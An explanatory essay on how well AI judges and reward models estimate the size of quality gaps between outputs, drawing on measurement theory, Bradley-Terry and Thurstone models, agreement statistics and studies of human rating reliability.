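# How well AI evaluators judge the size of a quality gap

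## What does it mean to judge the size of a quality gap?

AI evaluators are models that grade the outputs of other AI models. Developers use the grades to compare models and to train them, because people can read only a small part of what language models write. One kind of evaluator, the AI judge, is a language model prompted to score an output or to choose between two. The other kind, the reward model, is trained on a set of human preferences to give any output a single number, which developers then use as the signal in training.

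Researchers mostly test whether evaluators can pick the better of two outputs. They take pairs with a known verdict, usually a human one, and measure how often the evaluator prefers the same output. That share is its directional accuracy. It doesn't measure how well the evaluator judges the size of the quality gap between two outputs. An evaluator that picks the better answer every time might still rate correcting a comma and correcting a drug dose as equally large improvements. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the size of the gap is supposed to represent, which isn't obvious.

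Evaluators can express degree in several forms. The simplest is an absolute score. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge rate one response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and the gap between two responses is the difference between their scores. The guide's prompt for pairs has the judge pick only the better response, so the verdict includes degree only if the developer adds grades such as "slightly better" and "much better". A reward model's scores for two outputs convert into a win probability, the chance that a person would prefer one output to the other. A judge that looks for faults may rate the severity of each one as minor, major or critical. An evaluator can also attach a confidence level to its verdict.

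Win probability and confidence are easy to confuse. If 60% of people would prefer answer A, an ideal evaluator reports a win probability of 60% for A, though it can be almost certain that the majority prefers A. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system that includes an AI judge, points out more generally that labels, pairwise preferences and numeric scores measure different things, and that a score that correlates well is not necessarily calibrated.

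### How often, how much better, how much it matters

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs. If we measure each gap by the percentage of people who pick the better answer, both gaps are close to 100% and appear equally large.

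The counting measures choice frequency, or how often people would prefer A to B. The perceived gap is how much better A seems to someone who looks at both, on whatever scale that person is using. Importance is how much getting A instead of B matters to the reader or to whoever bears the consequences. The typo and the medical error have the same choice frequency but very different importance. Their perceived gaps probably differ too, though by how much depends on what the rater knows. Two dosage instructions that differ by a decimal point look almost the same, so a layperson could rate their quality only half a point apart.

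Choice frequency can also fail to reflect the size of the perceived gap when readers' tastes differ. Suppose half of all readers love a florid answer and dislike a terse one, and the other half feel the reverse. Each reader perceives a large gap, but the choice frequency is 50%, the same as for two indistinguishable answers.

At the other end of the range, choice frequency reaches 100% and cannot rise further as the gap grows. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, checked this on HelpSteer3, a public set of human preference judgments from NVIDIA. Its annotators give a number from −3 to 3, where the sign shows which answer they prefer and the size shows how strongly. The researchers held out one annotator's vote at a time, kept the cases in which all the remaining annotators agreed on direction, and measured how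 often the held-out vote agreed too. It agreed 96% of the time when the others' average strength was low, and every time when their average strength was middling (1,864 votes) or high (2,065 votes). These figures do not mean that people always agree about strong preferences, because they cover only pairs on which the other annotators were unanimous. Strength labels carry some information about how reproducible a verdict is, but choice frequency did not distinguish middling preferences from strong ones here.

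Mixing up frequency and importance can change which model looks best. In an illustration from Whitfill and Slocum, model A fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, and model B has better spelling and style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins two prompts out of three. Model A is better by 100 to 0.4. (To get at importance directly, they asked annotators what they would pay for each improvement.)

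Frequency and perceived gap can even point in opposite directions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a critique of training on human feedback, draws on a long line of psychological research on preference reversals, in which people choose A over B in a direct comparison but rate B higher on a numerical scale. On that evidence, people form some of their preference in response to the question, so a choice and a pair of ratings are not simply a coarse and a fine measurement of the same underlying preference.

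None of the three meanings is right for every purpose. Choice frequency is the natural quantity for a leaderboard that predicts which chatbot users will pick, and importance is the natural one for a developer deciding which failure to fix first. Problems arise when someone collects numbers under one meaning and interprets them under another, a mistake that the Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula in this field, makes very easy.

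### What kind of number a score is

The first question is what we can infer from the numbers on a rating scale. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry.

On an ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, only the order counts. Any transformation that keeps the order is allowed, so the grades 1, 2, 3 could just as well be 1, 2, 300. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal differences stand for equal amounts, and only transformations of the form x′ = ax + b are allowed. The zero is a convention, so 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C, but a rise of ten degrees is twice a rise of five on either scale. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one length is twice another. The only transformation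 allowed is multiplication by a constant.

A gap is the difference between two scores. To claim that one gap is twice another, an evaluator needs at least an interval scale, on which equal differences in score mean equal differences in quality. It doesn't need a ratio scale, because comparing gaps doesn't require knowing what zero quality would look like. An ordinal scale, which only ranks answers, isn't enough even to tell which of two gaps is larger. For example, if three answers score 0, 3 and 5, the lower gap is 3 and the upper gap is 2. Squaring the scores gives 0, 9 and 25, which keeps the answers in the same order but makes the lower gap 9 and the upper gap 16, so the upper gap is now larger.

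Grades from 1 to 5 are ordinal by default, so the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. Stevens thought that, strictly speaking, nobody should take means of ordinal data, and that such means are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. But he granted that the practice often leads to fruitful results and saw little use in outlawing it. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, arguing that leaderboards get distorted effects when they average ordinal judge scores as though they were interval data, and that collecting more scores cannot correct the distortion.

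Their alternative comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to combine marks from strict and lenient graders. It is the many-facet Rasch model, and its core fits on one line:

log [ P(grade k) / P(grade k−1) ] = quality − item difficulty − harshness − threshold k

Harshness is a grader's tendency to score everything low or high. The thresholds are the boundaries between neighbouring grades, and the analyst estimates them from the ratings instead of assuming they are evenly spaced. If the model fits, the quality term is on an interval scale even though the raw grades were not.

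*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied this model to nine language models, which rated 5,990 social media comments on a ten-item hate speech questionnaire that already had a scale built from human ratings. A scale built from the language models' ratings alone put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. The spacing of mild items, such as disrespect and insult, was also about the same as for people, but the most severe items (dehumanization, violence and calls for genocide) were much further apart. The thresholds for those three items were also out of order, so a higher answer option did not reliably correspond to a more hateful comment. The language models still agreed with one another on most of the items (Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic with a maximum of 1, was 0.76 for the violence item), which shows that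 raters can agree closely even when the rating scale does not work.

Judges can also use the same scale differently. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) considers two judges told to use the same five-point scale, one of which uses all five grades and the other only 3, 4 and 5. A one-point gap cannot mean the same thing for both. Human annotators differ in this way too. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. Uniform harshness does less damage, because taking one point off every score leaves the gaps unchanged, at least until scores pile up at the bottom of the scale.

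We can learn what a point on a judge's scale means by having the judge score answers of known quality. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports such a check on a scale from 1 to 5. Judges that were not shown the correct answer gave correct answers an average of 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32. A gap of 1.59 points, which may look moderate on a scale that spans four, was therefore the average difference between a correct answer and an incorrect one.

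### From choices to distances

Pairwise choices contain no scale at all, only wins and losses. The Bradley-Terry model supplies one. It assumes that each output has a hidden quality score r, and that

P(A preferred) = 1/(1+exp(-(rA-rB)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The formula can also be inverted to turn a share of wins into a gap, which is the logarithm of the odds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the usual way of training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on differences between scores. Training adjusts the scores until the formula makes the recorded choices as likely as possible. Because the formula uses only differences, adding a constant to every score for a given prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. The zero point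 for each prompt is therefore arbitrary, and a reward of 7 on one prompt and 5 on another does not by itself show that the first answer was better.

Bradley-Terry scores form an interval scale, in which the gaps are real distances, only if several assumptions hold about how people made the choices. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) lists these assumptions. Each output must have one fixed quality for a given prompt. Each annotator must perceive that quality with some personal bias added, and pick the output whose perceived quality is higher. The difference between an annotator's biases for the two outputs must follow the same standard logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails) for every prompt and every pair. If the curve is Gaussian instead, the result is an older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone,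 which gives slightly different distances from the same choices.

The requirement that the noise be the same everywhere is the one most likely to fail. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* showed that differences people notice equally often are equal only if the items are equally ambiguous, a condition that was commonly overlooked in the 1920s. His example uses three specimens of handwriting, A, B and C, each better than the one before. Judges disagree a little about how good A is, 1.5 times as much about B, and 1.5 times as much again about C. The specimens are placed so that 71% of judges prefer B to A and 71% prefer C to B. Yet the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B, because the greater disagreement offsets the effect of the greater distance on the judges' preferences. Thurstone thought equal ambiguity was a safe assumption for lifted weights but an unlikely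 one for English compositions, which chatbot answers resemble much more closely.

Khorasani and colleagues put the same point into the modern formula by dividing the gap by a noise scale q that depends on the prompt:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1+exp(-(rA-rB)/q))

If the quality gap and the noise scale q both double, every win probability stays the same, so wins and losses can reveal only the gap relative to the noise. A large difference in quality on a vague prompt, where annotators disagree about what the user wanted, may yield the same 70% win rate as a small difference on a clear prompt. A reward model with a single noise scale gives both the same gap.

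Reward models also have little data on each response. A public chatbot arena, in which users vote between two anonymous models, can estimate the models' scores well: Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison. One comparison is not enough to estimate a win rate, so the reward model has to infer the gap from similar responses elsewhere, and this inference is least reliable when the gap is large. Moving from 55% wins to 56% adds 0.04 to the Bradley-Terry gap, while moving from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. At 100% the formula gives an infinite gap, and the gap a reward model gives depends on how its training limits the scores. The error bound that Sun and colleagues derive for gaps contains the factor 1/(p(1−p)), which is 4 when choices split evenly and about 101 when they split 99 to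 1. They conclude that annotators should compare responses of fairly similar quality. Thurstone had already cautioned in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that proportions of .99 and .55 are not equally reliable measures of distance and should not be weighted equally.

The choices must also depend only on quality. Katoch and colleagues added terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for an answer's position, its length and whether the judge and the model came from the same provider. They fitted this formula to MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn questions, with GPT-4 as a judge. The provider term was 0.41 in favour of models from the judge's own provider, though they gave no confidence interval. An advantage of that size would turn an even contest into a 60% win rate, and the plain formula would count all of it as a difference in quality.

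If all of these conditions hold, the gap measures how reliably people can tell two outputs apart, in units of the noise in their own judgments. This is sometimes a fair proxy for how much better one output seems, but not for how important the difference is. The typo and the medical error both produce preference rates near 100%, where the formula is least informative anyway.

### Measures that ignore size, and measures that do not

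Directional accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher. Rank correlation, most commonly Spearman's, depends only on each output's place in the ranking. Replacing every score with its logarithm, or making any other change that keeps the order, therefore leaves both measures unchanged. As long as the order stays the same, an evaluator could score a trivial improvement and a vital one 0.01 apart or 50 apart without affecting either measure.

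An evaluator that ranks responses correctly but misjudges the gaps between them can still pick the best of several candidates. Sun and colleagues argue that this is all a reward model needs to do, because any order-preserving distortion of the true reward leads to the same best response. But the size of the gaps matters when scores are averaged, and leaderboards report averages, which much of training also tries to raise. If one model scores 5 and 5 on two prompts and another scores 2 and 7, the first has the higher mean, 5 to 4.5. Squaring every score preserves their order, but gives the second model the higher mean, 26.5 to 25.

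Five measures do depend on size in one way or another.

The ratio of mean gaps is the judge's average gap divided by the human average gap. A ratio above one means that the judge exaggerates gaps on average, and a ratio below one means that it scores good and bad outputs closer together than people do, which is called scale compression. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) uses this ratio to compare an AI judge with a human rater. Both scored code that software recovered from compiled programs, before and after a language model tidied it up. They largely agreed on the ranking, with a correlation of 0.77, but the judge's average gap was 2.8 times the human's.

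The slope of human gap on judge gap is the slope of a straight line fitted to a plot where each pair is a point, with the judge's gap on the horizontal axis and the human gap on the vertical axis. It estimates how much the human gap increases for each extra point in the judge's gap. If the judge uses the same units as humans, the ideal slope is one. A slope below one suggests that the judge exaggerates gaps, and a slope above one suggests that it compresses them.

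Mean absolute error is the average difference between the judge's number and the human one, ignoring signs. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports it for sentiment and toxicity ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, along with bias, which is the same average with signs kept. A judge that is half a point too high on one item and half a point too low on the next has an error of 0.5 and a bias of zero. Because one point means less on a long scale than on a short one, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a normalised version to compare three grading scales, including 0–5 and 0–100. The error on individual scores can also differ from the error on the gaps between them. A judge that scores everything one point too low has an error of 1 on scores and 0 on gaps.

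Expected calibration error measures how far an evaluator's stated confidence is from its accuracy. The analyst sorts verdicts into bins by stated confidence, finds the absolute difference in each bin between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of verdicts. If an evaluator claims 80% confidence on a hundred verdicts and is right on seventy, that bin has an error of ten percentage points. An evaluator can have a low error without distinguishing safe verdicts from doubtful ones. For example, one that always claims 75% confidence and is right three times in four has an error of zero.

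Quadratic-weighted kappa measures agreement between two sets of grades, and charges for each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a miss by two grades costs four times as much as a miss by one. The formula is

kappa = 1 − (mean squared disagreement) / (mean squared disagreement if the same grades were paired at random)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Squaring makes kappa sensitive to size, but it also assumes that the grades are equally spaced, which an ordinal scale does not guarantee.

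### Two judges and three pairs

An example shows how far these measures can disagree. Humans rate the gaps in three pairs of outputs as 1, 2 and 4. Judge X rates them as 3, 6 and 12, and judge Y rates them as 2, 2 and 2. Both judges prefer the right output in all three pairs.

| Measure | Judge X | Judge X, divided by three | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps (human: 1, 2, 4) | 3, 6, 12 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
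| Directional accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ratio of mean gaps | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Slope of human gap on judge gap | 0.33 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Mean absolute error of gaps | 4.67 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa (gaps as whole-number grades) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |

Judge X's gaps are three times too large, and its mean absolute error is more than four times that of judge Y. But the error is only one of scale, so dividing the gaps by three removes it entirely. Anyone with a few human ratings could find that factor.

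Judge Y's gaps carry no information about size, since it gives the same answer to a difference of 1 and a difference of 4. Its average gap is still within 15% of the human average, and its mean absolute error is only 1.00 point. No rescaling will help. Multiplying its gaps by 7/6 makes the ratio of means exactly one but raises the mean absolute error to 1.11. The slope is undefined because judge Y's gaps, which are on the horizontal axis, don't vary.

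Judge Y does better here on the ratio of mean gaps and the mean absolute error. Judge X does better on kappa, but only slightly until the units are corrected. A ratio near one is therefore of little use without some evidence that the judge gives larger gaps where humans do, and a ratio far from one may only reflect a difference in units.

### What noise does to the slope

The slope seems to be the natural tool for telling an X from a Y, but noise in real ratings distorts it.

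Keep the human gaps at 1, 2 and 4, and imagine a judge that rates each pair twice, one point too low the first time and one point too high the second. Its gaps are 0 and 2, then 1 and 3, then 3 and 5. On average this judge is exactly right. The slope of human gap on judge gap is 0.61. In general, random error in the judge's gaps multiplies the slope by V/(V+N), where V is the variance of the gaps that the judge would give without noise and N is the variance of the noise. Here V is 14/9 and N is 1. A slope of 0.61 would normally mean that the judge exaggerates, and this one does not. (As a recipe for predicting the human gap from a single noisy rating, 0.61 is the right multiplier. It is only wrong as a description of the judge's scale.)

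If the human ratings have the same noise instead and the judge is exact, the slope of human gap on judge gap is 1 again, although in a small sample the extra scatter could move it well above or below 1. But many analysts would plot judge gap against human gap and get a slope of 0.61, which on that plot looks like scale compression. With noise in both sets of ratings, both slopes are 0.61, so the same judge appears to exaggerate gaps on the first plot and compress them on the second.

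The ratio of mean gaps is less distorted by random rating errors, because they tend to cancel in an average. They cancel only if something other than the ratings decides which output is labelled A. If the analyst gives that label to whichever output the human preferred, noise inflates the mean human gap. For example, if a rater misjudges the gap between two equally good outputs by one point in a random direction, the recorded gap is one point in A's favour every time.

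Noise can shrink differences even when the judge only marks responses correct or incorrect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers a judge that accepts 90% of correct responses and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones. The expected share it marks correct is 0.6 times the true accuracy, plus 0.3. Two models with true accuracies of 50% and 80% would be expected to score 60% and 78%, so a 30-point difference shrinks to 18 points. Human labels on a sample of responses are enough to estimate the two error rates and correct the shrinkage. A slope can be corrected in a similar way if raters score some of the pairs twice, because the spread between repeat ratings gives an estimate of N.

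Few human baselines include repeat ratings, and those that do can show a lot of noise. The single human rater in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* scored four of the twenty pairs a second time. The two sets of scores differed by 0.94 points on average and matched exactly only a quarter of the time. On individual items, the judge's scores differed from the rater's about as much as the rater's own two scores differed from each other. The paper therefore bases its conclusion only on the average gap, where the judge exceeded the rater in 17 of the 20 pairs.

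## How reliably do people judge degree?

Researchers usually check an AI evaluator's estimates of quality gaps against human estimates, so it matters how well people agree with one another, and with themselves, about the size of a difference. If one careful reader puts two answers one point apart and another puts them three points apart, an evaluator that puts them two points apart hasn't obviously made a mistake. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgment since the 1950s, first with lights and sounds and later with sentences, paintings and lawsuits. People agree much better when they use a short scale with labelled ends than when they choose their own numbers. Averaging their answers helps a lot, provided they are all judging the same thing.

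### Magnitude estimation

Stevens, who classified the scales described above, also developed the best-known method for measuring perceived degree directly. In magnitude estimation, the experimenter shows a reference item, such as a light, and assigns it a number, say 100. Participants then give every other light a positive number in proportion: 200 if it seems twice as bright, 50 if it seems half as bright. The experimenter averages the logarithms of the numbers each light received and converts the result back to the original scale. This suits answers meant as ratios. If one participant gives a light 50 (half the reference) and another gives it 200 (double), the sensible average is 100, whereas the ordinary mean is 125.

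Stevens found that such averages tend to follow a power law,

sensation = k × intensity^a

where k depends on the units and the exponent a on the sense. For a patch of light in the dark, a is about 0.33, so the light must become about eight times as intense to look twice as bright. For the length of a line it is 1. For electric shock it is 3.5, so doubling the current makes the shock feel about eleven times as strong.

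Critics objected that people may not use numbers as ratios at all. We can test this without knowing anything about the sensation itself. A listener makes a tone twice as loud, then makes the result three times as loud. If "twice" and "three times" have their arithmetic meanings, the listener should end at the same level as when asked to make the original tone six times as loud. A weaker test checks only whether doubling and then tripling leads to the same level as tripling and then doubling. Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) ran both tests on loudness, and their listeners passed only the weaker one. The listeners seemed to have a consistent sense of ratio, but they didn't treat the numbers as having their arithmetic values.

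Ratings can misrepresent the size of a gap. If everyone reports the square root of what they feel, strengths of 1, 4 and 9 become 1, 2 and 3, so gaps of 3 and 5 both look like gaps of 1.

### The method applied to sentences

Sentences are a better comparison for chatbot answers than lights are, because no instrument can measure how acceptable a sentence is. Bard, Robertson and Sorace argued in 1996 that people could estimate acceptability in the same way as brightness or loudness (recounted in Keller, 2003, *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments*). They thought the usual rating scales were too crude to capture the information people could give.

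Weskott and Fanselow, in *Variance and Informativity in Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability*, disagreed. They pointed out that a single yes-or-no verdict is crude, but researchers work with averages, and the average of even four verdicts can take five values. They compared yes-or-no verdicts, ratings on a seven-point scale and magnitude estimates of German sentences that differed in word order. They judged each method by the share of the variation in people's answers that word order explained. The three methods were equally informative, but the magnitude estimates contained more unexplained variation. Three later experiments by the same researchers led to the same conclusion, although the extra variation appeared only in some circumstances.

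Weskott and Fanselow also mention two awkward findings by other researchers. In one experiment, the choice of reference sentence affected even the order in which people ranked the sentence types. In another, people readily rated some odd numbers as more typical odd numbers than others, though a number is either odd or it isn't. People will therefore give graded answers on a fine-grained scale even when the property they are rating doesn't come in degrees.

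*Quantifying sentence acceptability measures* (Langsford, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) gives the most thorough comparison. It used 300 sentences from a linguistics journal, arranged in 150 pairs, each with one sentence the experts accepted and one they didn't. Some participants rated sentences on a five-point scale. Others made magnitude estimates, after practising on the lengths of lines until their numbers were close enough. Participants also chose between two sentences, which were either one of the experts' pairs or drawn at random. The researchers used a Thurstone-type model to turn the choices between randomly drawn sentences into distances. To measure reliability, they had participants repeat everything after a distracting task, and then recruited a new group to do it once.

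Average scores were highly reliable under every method. Among the methods that place all sentences on a common scale, five-point ratings were the most reliable, and magnitude estimation was less reliable than Thurstone's model. Magnitude estimates also lost significantly more reliability when a new group of people replaced the original one. Much of that loss disappeared when the researchers standardised each person's numbers (subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread), so the two groups differed more in how they used numbers than in how they judged the sentences.

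The researchers also asked how often a statistical test on one of the 150 pairs would give a different verdict the second time.

| Method | Verdict changed, same people | Verdict changed, new people | No clear verdict the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 11 | 17 | 24 |
| Magnitude estimates, standardised | 15 | 21 | 35 |
| Magnitude estimates, logarithms only | 18 | 28 | 44 |
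| Thurstone distances from random choices | 12 | 18 | 31 |
| Random choices, share of wins | 26 | 27 | 49 |
| Choices within the experts' pairs | 13 | 15 | 11 |

Chance could explain the differences in how often verdicts changed, but not the differences in the last column. With the full number of participants, verdicts changed only between a clear preference and no clear preference, never from preferring one sentence to preferring the other.

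Direct choice within a pair was the most sensitive method, but this sensitivity also led people to disagree with the experts on 14 pairs. No other method produced more than two such disagreements. In one of the 14, people preferred "There are leaves green" to "There are leaves burnt", perhaps because they associate leaves with green. People who didn't see the two sentences side by side preferred "There are leaves burnt". A direct comparison can draw attention to a difference that hardly matters otherwise, so a lopsided vote is weak evidence of a large gap.

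Scores from different tasks correlated between 0.74 and 0.95. Langsford and colleagues found that when methods gave different results, they usually differed on the size of a difference and not its direction, so people, like AI evaluators, judge direction more reliably than size.

### Do ratings and choices give the same distances?

The highest of those correlations was between five-point ratings and the distances that Thurstone's model inferred from choices. This is good news for ratings, because the choice task had no rating scale that could impose its own spacing on the answers. (The choosers also rated sentences in a separate task, but the researchers took the ratings from one group of people and the choices from another.)

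Kattner and Gast (2022), in *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, made a similar comparison with the Bradley-Terry model. They showed 20 abstract paintings to 145 people, who rated each painting from −10 to 10, chose the one they liked better in all 190 possible pairs, and then rated the paintings again. After the researchers excluded one person who had chosen more or less at random, the model fitted the choices well. It gave the most popular painting a weight 16.6 times that of the least popular, which means a 94% chance of being chosen over it. When people compared the two directly, 137 of 144 (95%) chose the more popular one.

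Average ratings were a logarithmic function of these weights. Kattner and Gast rightly conclude that nobody should read the ratings as ratios, but the result is encouraging for judging gaps. The logarithm of a painting's weight is its hidden quality score r in the Bradley-Terry formula given earlier, so equal steps in average rating matched roughly equal steps in r. The two extreme paintings were about 6.5 rating points and 2.8 units of r apart. One rating point therefore corresponded to about 0.43 units of r, which gives the higher-rated painting a 61% win rate.

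The distances describe a group of people, so they mix how much people liked a painting with how much their tastes differed. In a second experiment, with photographs of faces, the plain Bradley-Terry model failed and the researchers had to add the gender of the face as a separate factor. The two rounds of painting ratings correlated at 0.92, and the order was stable. But the average rating rose by almost a point between rounds, and it rose more for some artists than for others, which changed some of the gaps.

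### Outrage in points and in dollars

People's ratings on open-ended numerical scales are least reliable when they have no reference item. In the Exxon-funded study *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) described lawsuits by injured customers to 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. The ten basic cases came in 28 versions, which varied the size of the company and sometimes the harm to the customer. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was from 0 to 6, another used the same range to rate how severely to punish it, and a third set punitive damages in dollars.

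The researchers then built artificial juries. For each version of a case, they drew a fresh set of 12 answers at random and took the median as the jury's verdict. They correlated the two sets of 28 verdicts and repeated this many times. The typical correlation was 0.87 for outrage, 0.89 for punishment and 0.42 for dollars. With 30 people per jury, the correlations rose to 0.95 for outrage, 0.97 for punishment and 0.80 for dollars. In the case that people punished most severely, the 95% range of jury awards ran from $500,000 to $15 million.

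Sunstein and colleagues explain this as magnitude estimation without a reference item, which leaves each person to invent their own unit. One person may score two cases 200 and 500, while another scores them 10 and 25. Both rate the second case 2.5 times as bad as the first, but their gaps are 300 and 15. A personal unit therefore does more harm than uniform harshness, because it multiplies every gap.

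Taking logarithms turns the private unit back into a constant that cancels. The researchers accept that the logarithms of real jury awards are fairly predictable, but companies have to pay in dollars. They suggest asking jurors for a punishment rating and converting it to dollars with a formula based on a large sample. Even without a formula, the 12-person punishment ratings correlated better with the whole sample's median awards, which estimate what the community would award, than the 12-person dollar awards did (0.77 versus 0.69).

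Artificial juries don't deliberate. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews a later series of jury experiments in which deliberation made awards both larger and more variable.

In the same study, every participant judged one case alone before seeing the other nine. People rated a case nearer the middle of the scale when they saw it alone, and spread the cases out once they could compare them. The effect was modest compared with how widely the dollar amounts varied. But it means that people who rate outputs one at a time will tend to give smaller gaps than people who have seen the whole range. An AI judge could therefore seem to exaggerate gaps when compared with isolated ratings, even if it roughly matches the ratings of people who saw the whole range.

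### Graded preferences between AI answers

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected graded preferences to train reward models. Three to five annotators judged each pair of responses to a prompt. They chose from six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) through −1 and 1 (slightly better) to 3 (the second is much better), or rejected both responses as invalid. The researchers left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for small differences.

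The same annotators had just rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and the pooled preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two ratings. This shows that people are consistent within one sitting. It is weaker evidence that ratings and preferences measure the same thing, because an annotator who has just rated two responses 4 and 2 knows which one they should prefer. Where the two ratings were equal, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs, so the comparison captured differences that the ratings did not capture.

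Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.489 on the raw labels. This statistic weights each disagreement by the square of its size, and it reflects disagreement about which response is better as well as by how much. Two annotators who prefer the same response can be at most two grades apart, a squared distance of 4, while two who prefer different responses can reach a squared distance of 36. Much of the shortfall from perfect agreement could therefore come from annotators who preferred different responses.

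To clean the data, the researchers then kept only the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where those three still spanned more than two points. Kappa rose to 0.843. When they also dropped the pairs whose average grade rounded to zero, 22% of the sample, kappa rose to 0.878.

Most of that rise is a matter of arithmetic, as an extreme case shows. Suppose three annotators ignore the responses and each choose one of the six grades by rolling a die. Their kappa is 0. Now keep only the pairs on which their three grades happen to span two points or less, which is 28% of them. On nearly all of these, the three grades fall on the same side of zero, so the annotators seem to agree about which response is better and never differ by much about how much better it is. Kappa on the surviving pairs is 0.83. Dropping the averages that round to zero raises it to 0.86. (Distances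 here are differences between the grades themselves, so −1 and 1 are two apart.)

The real annotators weren't grading at random. Their raw kappa was well above 0, and the spread rule removed 10% of their pairs, compared with 72% for dice rolls. Having up to five grades to pick three from also helped keep that share low. The raw kappa and the share of discarded pairs distinguish the annotators from dice, but the final kappa barely does. The filtering wasn't wrong, since Wang and colleagues wanted clean training labels and probably got them. But the final kappa of 0.878 measures agreement among labels that had already passed a test of agreement, so an AI evaluator that must grade every pair shouldn't have to match it.

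He, Shan and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* when they sorted benchmark items by how much people agreed. Six people had rated how well each of 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on code changes) described the change and explained the reason for it. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of messages for the description and 21% for the reason. Nearly half the messages fell into the group with the least consensus, where Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.24 and 0.40.

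Selecting items that people dispute distorts the comparison in the other direction. The researchers chose those items because the human raters disagreed on them, so a scorer whose ratings weren't used in the selection can look better than the panel. He et al. checked this by treating one held-out human rater as the judge. On disputed code summaries, that rater showed the same apparent advantage over the panel as GPT-4-turbo did.

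### The reference depends on who is asked

So far the disagreement has been among people doing the same job in the same way. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) studied two panels that each agreed internally but not with each other. The panels, one of three experts and one of five crowdworkers, had rated every summary in SummEval, a public set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of 100 news articles by 16 systems. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had an AI judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, rate the same summaries.

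| Correlation | Lowest of the four qualities | Highest of the four qualities |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge with expert average | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| AI judge with crowd average | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Expert average with crowd average | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| One crowdworker with the other four | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The crowdworkers agreed with one another too well to have been answering at random. The experts predicted the crowd's answers no better than the judge did, so the judge's failure to predict them wasn't due to its being too weak. Increasing the judge's size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd was near zero at every size.

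The experts and the crowd seem to have measured different things. Differences between summarisation systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings and about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The crowd's ratings depended more on the news article. They are therefore nearly useless for comparing summarisation systems, however reliable they are.

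Narayanan doesn't claim to know why the panels diverged, or that the experts were right. Both groups had the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and could see their colleagues' scores in the second. Agreement among the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds. Some of that rise may come from careful correction of mistakes and some from conformity, but the figures don't show how much comes from each.

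### What averaging can repair

Averaging removes errors that differ from rater to rater. If R is the reliability of a single rater, meaning the correlation between two interchangeable raters, the reliability of the average of k raters is

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

A single SummEval crowdworker's coherence ratings had a reliability of 0.49, and the average of five crowdworkers' ratings had a reliability of 0.83. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it would take about twenty crowdworkers to reach 0.95. Even a perfect judge of whatever the panel measures could expect to correlate with the panel's average no higher than the square root of that average's reliability, which is 0.91 for five crowdworkers.

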